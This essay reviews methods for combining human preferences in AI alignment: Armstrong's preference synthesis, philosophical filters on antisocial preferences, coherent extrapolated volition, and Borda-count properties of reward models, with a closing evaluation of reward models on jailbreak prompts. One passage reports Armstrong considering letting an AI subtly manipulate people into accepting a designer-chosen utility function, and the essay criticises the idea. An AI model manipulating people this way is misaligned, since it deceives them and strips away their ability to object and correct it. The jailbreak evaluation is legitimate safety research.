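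If an object on the floor has a utility of zero, the energy formula gives a rube a utility of about 0.52 in the correct bin and −0.52 in the wrong one. These values are a compromise between the comparison of the two bins, which suggests 0.5 and −0.5, and the comparisons with the floor, which suggest 0.6 and −0.6. For a blegg, the values are about 0.46 and −0.46.

The robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt, so nothing links the belt positions to the rest of the scale. Armstrong handles such cases by setting the average of each unconnected group to the same value, here zero. With four belt positions, a blegg scores 0.15 at the left end, then 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 as it moves right, and −0.25 once it leaves the room. A blegg at the left end now counts as better than one on the floor, though the robot has no such preference. When a reader asked why he used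 this convention, Armstrong replied that he had no information to distinguish the groups. He calls the belt values very odd and imagines that the robot would dislike them too.

The robot can correct them because it has meta-preferences, or preferences about its own preferences. One is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. If this meta-preference has a weight of 0.1, it subtracts 0.1 from the weight of every preference that doesn't mention a bin. Both belt preferences fall to zero, so all the belt values disappear. Armstrong notes that this may seem surprising, since the belt values in the illustration range from 0.15 to −0.25 and so differ by more than the meta-preference's weight. It happens because the meta-preference acts on the weights of the individual preferences, not on the utilities they produce. A meta-preference of weight 0.1 could therefore delete any number of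 preferences of weight 0.1 while reducing a preference of weight 1 by only a tenth.

Another meta-preference is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. With a weight of 0.04, it moves each pair of bin weights towards their midpoint, so 1.0 and 0.9 become 0.96 and 0.94. The value of a correctly sorted rube falls to about 0.50, and that of a correctly sorted blegg rises to about 0.49. A weight of 0.05 would make them equal. Armstrong intends this gradual effect. In people, too, a vague wish to follow a formal code of conduct shouldn't override a strong love for someone.

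The robot can also have preferences about how a person's preferences are combined. Armstrong's example is an optional rule that subtracts each preference's standard deviation from its average weight before the system combines them. A preference with an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 then counts for 0.3, less than a steadier one with a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which counts for 0.35. This helps if the variation comes from careless answers, but does harm if someone answers unsteadily because the question is painful and important.

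The optional rule and the ordinary procedure it would change each have a weight. If these weights are 0.5 and 1, the final utility function gives one-third weight to the discounted version and two-thirds to the ordinary one. Armstrong points out that the result depends heavily on the default weight of the ordinary procedure. The robot's answers don't supply that number, so a designer has to choose it.

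In an example with two robots, the first robot's preference changes over time. When asked in advance, it cares equally about its own sorting and the other robot's. Once they start, it cares more about its own until it has caught up. Armstrong would use a meta-preference to decide which attitude counts. If the robot wants the system to use its later judgement but wrongly predicts what that judgement will be, the system uses the actual later judgement.

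The last complications involve objects the robot has never seen. A purple cube might count as nothing, as a partial rube, or as something that belongs in its own bin. The robot's existing preferences fit all three readings, so the result depends on how the learning algorithm extends its concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on further meta-preferences. If stranger objects arrive, such as ones that change shape or radiate light, a cautious robot might press a button to keep them away, since it could lose utility by mishandling them. A robot that cares only about bleggs and rubes in bins would ignore them.

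### Objections to the synthesis

Some critics doubt that the system could obtain accurate weights. One commenter on the toy model points out that people struggle to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice the inconsistency. Someone who rates a ruined meal 3 and a ruined career 10 may think the career matters far more than three times as much. The commenter therefore suggests that the system learn about such distortions from evidence other than survey answers. That would help, but the developer must still assume which part of an answer is distortion, as with the chocolate bids.

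Another commenter objected to the step from partial preferences to general ones. He valued the existence of good conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system had any, and he doubted that standard machine learning could solve such a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but he assigned the problem to the earlier task of working out what people's concepts refer to, which leaves it just as hard.

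A longer reply by another forum author compared the agenda with early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until large models with more computing power outperformed that approach. The author thought that Armstrong had specified too many parts before anyone understood how to learn values. He also distrusted the meta-preferences, because people often state rules for their own reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Language models have since strengthened part of this criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that they may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. But the Occam's razor result still applies to a larger model that learns from behaviour alone. Such a model may learn what people mean by "fair" without learning how much fairness should weigh against kindness.

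Armstrong's main defence is that the synthesis can be rough and still avoid disaster. If it includes all of a person's preferences, it includes strong general ones, such as the preference that nobody should kill everyone. A system would not abolish human relationships to spare people pain, because most people don't want total loneliness. One commenter asked whether he was relying on the AI system's intelligence to guarantee a procedure that was supposed to guide it. Armstrong clarified that if the ideal synthesis was a good definition of what people want, a clever system could approximate it well enough to avoid obvious failures. This argument doesn't protect against a mistake in the procedure itself.

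People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine told someone what they really preferred, the person would almost inevitably disagree. He suggests involving people in constructing their utility function, and at one point considers letting the system subtly manipulate them into accepting one that its designers are confident is safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less, and that it would be better to let them change the function and learn from the consequences. The commenter's position fits Armstrong's own account better, because if there is no true utility function to check the constructed one against, the person's objection is some of the best available evidence that the construction has gone wrong.

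The synthesis covers a person's preferences at one moment, but Armstrong also considers averaging them over a longer period. A short period gives passing urges more influence, while a long one leaves more room for drift or manipulation. Future preferences also can't be consulted in advance, such as the wish to quit that a twenty-year-old smoker will have at sixty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that averaging would require weights for a person's past, present and future selves, and would treat a life as a collection of separate moments.

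The deepest disagreement is about whether all of a person's values can be compared on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two options are good and bad in such different ways that the person may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

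Suppose the person prefers freedom to its absence and security to poverty, each with a weight of 1. The system adds half a point for each good an option provides and subtracts half a point for each it lacks. Staying and leaving each provide one good and lack the other, so both total zero. If staying also comes with a slightly nicer flat, worth 0.01, the system concludes that the person should stay. That would be right if the options had been exactly equal, but a person who can't compare freedom with security wouldn't normally choose on the basis of the flat.

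Armstrong could reply that the person's own mental exchange rate should determine the trade-off, or that a meta-preference could express a refusal to trade. But if the person can't weigh two values against each other, they have no exchange rate between them. A meta-preference can change the weights, but the result is still a utility function, which ranks any two options or treats them as equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes people as judging options separately by each value, weighing the values against one another where they can, and leaving some options unranked. An AI system can represent unranked options in its model of a person by giving each option a range of utilities. If staying is worth between 3 and 6 and leaving between 4 and 5, the model ranks neither above the other.

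The paper accepts a single scale for narrow tasks. People can weigh quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, without much difficulty. Armstrong's method suits such cases well, but he designed it for AI systems that might determine most of humanity's future, where hard conflicts between values are much more likely. A system that leaves a conflict unresolved can ask the person to choose if there is time. If it has to act alone, it needs a further rule that the person's preferences don't provide.

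## Excluding preferences because of their content

Once a system has built a utility function for each person, it can add the functions together. But each function includes the person's wishes about other people's lives as well as their own. Someone may want a neighbour to be happy, to change religion or to suffer. The designer has to decide whether such wishes count as much as the neighbour's own.

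The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority that most citizens dislike so much that merely knowing it exists upsets them. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, removing the minority would increase total utility. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reviews the replies to this case. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, thought that real bigots never feel strongly enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But the total also depends on the number of bigots, so however mild their dislike, persecution would increase total utility if they outnumbered their victims by enough. Chang adds that less extreme decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration, may be close enough that xenophobic preferences would decide them.

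The economist Amartya Sen compared two policies. In one, a government moves money from a rich person to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen assumed that each person ends up with the same utility under both policies. A rule that uses only utilities has to rank the policies equally, so anyone who thinks torture is worse must also consider where the utility comes from.

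### Preferences that might not count

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the utilitarian sum, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from it. One example is an employee's wish for a colleague's project to fail when he has nothing to gain. As Chang explains, Harsanyi based people's duties to one another on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful employee still belongs to the moral community, and his other preferences count in full.

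The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion that covers external preferences, which concern what other people get, but not personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for themselves. A white applicant may support a law school's ban on Black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. External preferences needn't be hostile. Wanting to ban contraception on moral grounds is one, and so is wanting members of one's own group to do well.

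A preference can also rest on a false belief. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers drug B because he wrongly thinks it works better than drug A. Harsanyi would instead count Ron's informed preference for drug A, the one Ron would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. Harsanyi would also disregard "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive urge to wash one's hands or a taste someone fakes because it is fashionable.

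Adaptive preferences are those people form by getting used to having little. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have long been deprived may stop wanting what they don't expect to get, so a survey of their wishes finds little dissatisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not protest their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust.

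Deleting an adaptive preference without replacing it would make matters worse. If a woman asks for little because she expects little, ignoring her request leaves her with no influence. A system would have to estimate what she would want if she had better options, or use a standard that doesn't depend on her wants. Nussbaum proposed such a standard, a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including being adequately nourished. Either remedy can insult people. Someone who becomes disabled and reports a good life may have found new things worth wanting, and an observer who dismisses the report as adaptation ignores some of the best evidence about that life.

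### Three ways to treat wishes about others

Armstrong considers three options in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. A system could weight each person's utility function by some measure of intensity and add them up. It could first remove all preferences about other people. Or it could remove only the anti-altruistic ones, such as wishes for others to suffer.

Suppose an AI system manages the public halls in a town of 1,000 people and can accept or refuse bookings for a religious minority's ceremonies. Suppose also that the preference strengths below measure everyone's utility on a common scale.

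| People | What they want | Strength each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 in the majority | Easier bookings for their own events | 0.1 | 90 for refusing |
| 600 of the majority | That nobody practise this religion | 0.15 | 90 for refusing |
| 100 of the majority | That the minority suffer | 0.5 | 50 for refusing |
| 200 of the majority | That the minority be free to worship | 0.6 | 120 for accepting |
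| All 100 in the minority | To hold their ceremonies | 0.8 | 80 for accepting |

The mild disapproval of the 600 outweighs the minority's own interest by 90 to 80, so the decision depends on which preferences the system counts.

| Preferences counted | For refusing | For accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 230 | 200 | Refuse |
| All except anti-altruistic ones | 180 | 200 | Accept |
| Only those about one's own life | 90 | 80 | Refuse |

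Armstrong worries that simple addition may give a majority too much power. But removing all preferences about other people would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the wish that others have basic human rights. In the example, this filter removes the hostile wishes along with 120 units of support for the minority. The ceremonies then lose because the other 900 people want easier bookings, an ordinary preference that no filter for malice would remove.

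A designer who dislikes this result could delete the wishes to restrict others and keep the wishes for others to be free. Accepting the ceremonies would then win 200 to 90. But this filter treats two moral views about the same ceremonies differently, so the designer needs an argument for why the wish for freedom should count and the disapproval shouldn't.

Keeping benevolent preferences has a drawback too, because the minority's access to the halls would depend on how many other people liked them. If the 200 sympathisers stopped caring, the filter for anti-altruistic preferences would leave 180 units for refusing and 80 for accepting. Dworkin objected to external preferences because they create this dependence, and he called counting them a form of double counting. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, likewise argues that counting a pure concern for other people's welfare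 counts that welfare more than once. He would still count the happiness that someone gets from seeing others do well.

Armstrong thinks removing only anti-altruistic preferences might be a desirable compromise. This filter would exclude a wish to punish someone for the sake of abstract justice, but keep a wish to punish as a deterrent or on a victim's behalf. He suggests that people might agree to the filter in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different views negotiate. Most people care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's, so the filter might win majority support.

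He admits that anti-altruistic preferences are hard to define, because a wish for higher status is hard to tell apart from a wish that others have lower status. If an office ranks five colleagues, nobody can rise from third to second unless someone else falls, so a person's choices among rankings can't show which wish they have. It might help to ask whether they would be just as pleased if the colleague ranked above them left for a better job. Someone who says no probably wants that colleague to do badly, but someone who says yes may still want to rank above whoever remains, and it is unclear whether that wish is anti-altruistic.

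Dworkin's distinction has a similar problem. Chang points out that Dworkin never defines the "goods" that personal preferences are about. If having one's wishes about other people fulfilled is itself a good, every external preference is also a personal one.

Reducing the weight of a suspect preference doesn't solve the problem either. If the disapproval in the example counted at a tenth of its strength, each disapproving person would add 0.015 units, and it would take about 5,300 of them to outweigh the minority's 80 units. A system used across a country could easily have that many disapproving users. Chang therefore argues that external preferences should have no weight.

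### Goodin's case for laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls filtering preferences "laundering". His *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) distinguishes output filters, which rule out certain decisions whatever people want, from input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the calculation. Constitutional rights are mostly output filters, and Goodin thinks they don't go far enough because hostile preferences can still influence the choice among the remaining options. For example, a booking system that is forbidden to refuse a minority's ceremonies could still give them the coldest hall at the worst hour. Goodin also believes that counting a wish to degrade people shows them disrespect, even if the wish doesn't affect the decision.

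Input filters are harder to apply, however, because a system has to know why people want what they want. Dworkin favoured rights partly because it is impossible to tell from a vote how much of it comes from external preferences. The same is true of an annotator's choice between two answers. A developer could ask annotators for their reasons, but those who knew which reasons were disqualified could give different ones. Goodin accepts a similar limit on his proposal to ban racist arguments from legislative debate, since representatives could still vote for racist reasons. A developer who can't see people's motives may need output filters, such as a rule that the system must never help to exclude a religious group.

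Goodin tries to base laundering on people's own preferences as far as possible. A choice made without enough information may misrepresent what someone wants. An addict may wish not to want the drug. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying healthy, and Goodin would let the preference implied by those plans override the refusal. People may also agree to give up their wishes about one another's lives so that each is protected from the others' wishes. His last reason, which resembles Harsanyi's, is that if sympathy is the reason for satisfying people's preferences, it can't require anyone to satisfy cruel ones.

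This approach is less convincing for people who fully endorse their own hatred. Goodin argues that even a sadist implicitly wants public policy to recognise other people's dignity, because without that recognition humiliating a person would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. But this is a claim about psychology, and some sadists may simply enjoy causing pain. Mutual agreement is also a weak basis for protecting people who can offer nothing in return. Goodin concedes that a majority will never need some minorities to show it the same restraint, so only moral principle can explain why it would tolerate rules that protect them.

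### Whose values the filter imposes

A filter ignores something people sincerely want because somebody else thinks it shouldn't count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin's charge of double counting by suggesting that excluding external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The burden is also uneven, because a believer or campaigner whose deepest convictions concern how everyone should live loses a great deal, while someone who mainly wants good food and a quiet street loses almost nothing.

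Dworkin's filter also excludes some personal preferences if they derive from moral views. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they believe in it. If their satisfaction doesn't count, the time they spend recycling looks wasted, and a planner has a reason to discourage them. Chang would instead count moral convictions when they shape how people want to live their own lives, and exclude those that people want to impose on others. This rule would count a wish not to encounter pornography in the street, but not a wish that nobody else look at it in private.

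A designer who filters out no preferences still makes a moral choice, because a wish for someone's suffering then counts just like a wish for food. Chang argues that utilitarians who count political convictions may have to sacrifice some people's interests to satisfy believers in a popular theory that the utilitarians think is false. Dworkin went further and argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself if it counts a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences matter less, because utilitarianism is founded on weighing everyone's preferences equally. Chang considers this an overstatement, since a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the wishes of people who believe it. He also notes that Dworkin's argument would exclude preferences based on egalitarian theories other than utilitarianism, such as Rawls's.

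Designers can't avoid making a choice, since using an unfiltered sum is also a choice, but a narrow filter is easier to justify than a wide one. People of very different faiths and politics could accept a rule against counting anyone's suffering in a policy's favour, while many of them would reject a rule that discards their moral views. A developer could also put the choice of filter to a public vote, but would have to count the votes unfiltered, because filtering them would assume an answer to the question being voted on.

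*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests another way to collect judgements. It criticises developers for confusing judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. Annotators can judge whether an answer demeans a religious group without revealing whether they like the group. Somebody still has to choose the norm, but others can read and dispute it.

### Changing preferences instead of deleting them

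Counting Ron's informed preference instead of his actual one is an example of idealisation, in which a system replaces what people want with what they would want under better conditions. In the town example, suppose the 600 disapprove of the minority's religion only because they wrongly believe that its ceremonies spread disease. Correcting that belief removes their 90 units, so accepting the ceremonies wins by 200 to 140 even if the system counts all remaining preferences.

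Better information won't always change what people want, though. Harsanyi allows that an addict may consider all the facts carefully and still decide to keep using the drug, in which case that is his informed preference. A cruel person may likewise remain cruel after learning everything relevant, so idealising preferences doesn't remove the need to filter out antisocial ones.

Ng argues that Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones, taken to their logical conclusion, favour counting happiness instead of preferences. Harsanyi's reply to happiness theories is that people want real success and real love, not illusions of them. A system that aimed only at happiness would have no reason to respect that wish.

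The most ambitious form of idealisation is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) presented in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an objective for a "Friendly AI". The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but mistakenly chooses box A. Although his decision is for box A, his volition is for box B, so someone who knows where the diamond is would help him by handing him box B.

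Under the proposal described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI system would similarly predict what all existing people would want if they knew everything the system knew, could consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control. The system would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

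Requiring agreement partly filters out harmful preferences, since people rarely share a wish to harm their own group. But agreement among "most people" can leave out a small minority. If the town's 900 other residents still wanted to refuse the ceremonies after idealisation, that would be 90% agreement. Requiring more agreement would protect the minority better but leave more questions unanswered, and the system would need a default for those.

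The description of the ideal conditions also reflects its author's values. Yudkowsky includes being "more the people we wished we were", which favours people's ideals over their habits, although some people's ideals are harsher than their habits. He also imagines that people "had grown up farther together", which assumes that a longer shared upbringing would improve their values. Someone who wants to become wiser might go to a church or a philosophy class, and their values might end up different depending on which they chose. Armstrong's synthesis reduces this risk by allowing only short hypothetical questions.

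Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with complicated goals. Even then, people would find it hard to challenge the result. If a system predicted that the 600 would stop disapproving after enough reflection, neither they nor the developer could test the prediction directly, and the system could treat their objections as errors that reflection would correct.

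## What a reward model does when people disagree

In standard reward-model training, the developer fits one set of scores to annotators' choices, usually without filtering or idealising what they want. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

### The Borda theorem

An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For a single prompt, let $q(z)$ be the probability that the developer draws answer $z$ for a comparison, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a tie counting as half. The Borda count of $y$ is then

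$$B(y) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and so knows all these shares. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others, and that a best set of finite scores exists. It does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people correctly. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

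The proof is short. Fitting the model means choosing the scores $r$ that minimise

$$L(r) = -\sum_y \sum_z q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves $L$ unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = B(y)$$

The left side is the model's prediction of how often $y$ beats a random alternative, and the right side is how often it really does. The function $f(t) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ increases with $t$, and the equation can be written as $B(y) = f(r(y))$, with the same $f$ for every answer. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

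The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did several others later, but they all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern version in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for AI training and concluded that a developer who pools many people's comparisons is running an election under Borda's rule.

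### Why red beats blue

The rule can overturn a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | People who prefer it to red | to blue | to green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
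| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins 7 to 6, although three of the five people rank blue first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares puts red about 0.31 points ahead of blue, and blue about 1.24 points ahead of green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer red to green, when everyone does. These errors cancel, so red's predicted average win rate is the correct 70%, as the theorem requires.

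Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether this happens in an actual language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a population with these preferences and used them to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by standard RLHF. The trained model chose red with a probability close to one. When they removed green from the options, it chose blue almost every time, even though nobody had ranked green first or changed their opinion of red and blue. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Arrow's four conditions. The researchers recommend replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries, a rule that picks blue in both cases.

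How often green appears also matters. Red has the higher Borda count if green makes up more than 20% of the answers the developer draws for comparison, and blue does if green makes up less than 20%. A language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, so how often it writes each answer helps determine which group's preferred answer the reward model scores higher.

Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a smaller group loves. Everyone in the example ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. On a divisive political question, an even-handed answer could score above two partisan ones even if most annotators would rather read one of the partisan answers. Defenders say this finds compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics say it rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer loses as many points from its opponents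 as it gains from its admirers. With only two answers, there is no middle option and the rule reduces to majority voting.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three supporters of blue falsely ranked green second and red last, green would rise to 5 points and red would fall to 4, so blue would win with the 6 points it already had.

### Majority labels and later training

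Some developers ask several people to judge the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, which treats the minority's judgments as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems have used data processed in this way. Fitting a reward model to majority labels changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

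In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to none, so blue comes first with two wins. The Copeland rule follows the majority here, but it counts blue's narrow victories the same as red's unanimous one. The labels also no longer contain any disagreement, so the fitted scores would keep moving apart for as long as training continued. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda result still holds with such a penalty.

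Three of the five people were against red, but the next stage of training magnifies red's lead of 0.31 points. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies red's odds against blue by about 21, so a language model that started out equally likely to name each colour would answer red about 95% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is about 450, and the model would answer red almost every time.

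Magnification can also turn an exact tie into certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a population whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle, so that all three colours have the same Borda count. Standard RLHF produced a model that chose green with a probability of one, presumably because chance variation in sampling and training had given green a slightly higher score. A developer who saw only the finished system would see a firm preference for green that the population did not have.

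### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count compares each answer with a random alternative, so an answer's score depends on how many versions of the other answers are in the pool. Suppose the colour options include four almost identical shades of blue, and nobody cares which shade they get. Red now has 13 points, 8 from the two people who prefer it to each of the blues and 5 from beating green. Each shade of blue has 13.5 points, 3 against red, 3 against green and 7.5 from ties with the other shades. All four blues now rank above red only because the list contains more shades of blue.

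A language model can easily produce a pool like this, because it may write the same advice in a dozen ways and less familiar advice only once. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Halpern and colleagues describe a test for this problem that Procaccia and colleagues devised. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer gives the copy nearly the same score as the original and barely changes any other score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test. To repair it, they treat possible answers as points in a space, assign every point to the nearest answer in the pool, and weight each answer by the size of its region. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the four blues together cover the region that one blue covered before,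 they share its weight and red returns to first place. The repair removes the effect of duplicates, but the method still follows Borda's rule, so red wins even though a majority prefers blue.

The guarantee depends on the space being bounded and on people's preferences changing only gradually from one point to nearby ones. The second condition can fail under ordinary measures of text similarity. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, but any sensible annotator would strongly prefer one to the other. A developer who uses the repair must decide what makes two answers similar, and a poor choice could make the method discount an answer that people regard as quite different.

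### Ranking the worse answer higher when everyone agrees

A real reward model cannot score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters for all answers and raising one score changes others. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. All the usual voting rules, including Borda's, would rank the first answer higher in that case.

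A small example shows how the failure can happen. A reward model scores answers using only their accuracy and number of jokes, with a fixed weight for each. All 100 annotators value accuracy. Sixty also like jokes and value one joke as much as three units of accuracy, while the other forty dislike jokes by the same amount. Each annotator compares every pair from a set of four answers and always picks the one they value more.

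| Answer | Accuracy | Jokes | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 40 | −20 | 0.49 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0.26 |

Everyone prefers A to B, since A is slightly more accurate and otherwise the same. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives accuracy a weight of about −0.11 and jokes a weight of about 0.16, so B scores higher. The negative weight on accuracy comes from the other comparisons. Sixty people prefer C to B and the same sixty prefer D to B, so C and D should have fairly similar leads over B in score. But C has ten times as many jokes as D, so a positive weight on jokes alone would make its lead ten times as large. C is also very accurate, so a negative weight on accuracy reduces that lead. A and B differ so little that ranking them in the wrong order has almost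 no effect on the overall fit.

Ge and colleagues proved that examples of this sort exist for a broad family of training methods that includes Bradley–Terry. Their reward model takes a fixed list of features and learns only the weights. Some developers build reward models this way, by adding one trainable layer to a frozen language model, but many also train the features. Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that the failure extends to richer models. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight the training loss that restores unanimity. The theorem does not show that the failure is common. The gap between A and B is only about 0.01 points, and a failure that small would barely alter a trained system's behaviour.

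Dong and colleagues ask more generally how freely real reward models can score answers. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the score from that list. Two answers with the same representation therefore get the same score, however differently people feel about them. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into two parts. One arises because the representation leaves out some differences between answers, and the other because no single score can fit some preferences, such as a cycle. They measured both parts on artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. Longer representations reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at a medium length.

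A model with a longer list can always leave the extra numbers unused, so its best possible fit cannot be worse. The rise in total error probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores, and it does not give developers a reason to prefer a cruder representation. A richer representation brings a reward model closer to the conditions of the Borda theorem, so the model makes fewer mistakes like the one about A and B, but its ranking still goes against the majority that prefers blue.

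The theorem and practice also differ in the amount of data on each pair. The colour experiment had nearly 700 labels for each pair of colours, while a real dataset may have only one label for each pair of answers. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. The Borda theorem is therefore a good guide to how a reward model combines opinions on answers that many people have judged, but a less certain guide when labels are sparse.

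### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. Others are the day of the week, a passing error of judgement, and the instructions a particular annotator was following.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. The reward model has no data on who is rich, so it learns only that most users prefer other content, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for richer students, but poorer ones may not find out how they could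 afford college. The Borda count reflects the poorer students' preference for the information but not how much they need it.

Hidden context does not always distort the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average utility if the hidden variation is random, independent across answers and identically distributed for all of them, and if the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. Carelessness might meet these conditions, but family income does not, because it changes the value of the grant information far more than the value of advice about essay deadlines.

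If the company recorded each user's income, it could give that information to the reward model or fit a separate model for each group. Often nobody has recorded the relevant fact, or knows what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, the model gives answer $a$ an average score $\mu_a$ and a spread, the standard deviation $s_a$. The probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

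$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A second version divides the scale into ten evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement in the data, so collecting more data would not make it disappear.

The spreads also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

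$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average of the squared spreads}}$$

The value is near 1 when the answers themselves explain most of the variation in scores, and low when much of the variation depends on information the model isn't given.

### Testing the method on conflicting instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. Annotators had judged part of it by which answer was more helpful and part by which was less harmful. With the original labels, the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it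 used the same standard as they did.

They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. They also checked how often each reward model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

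| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

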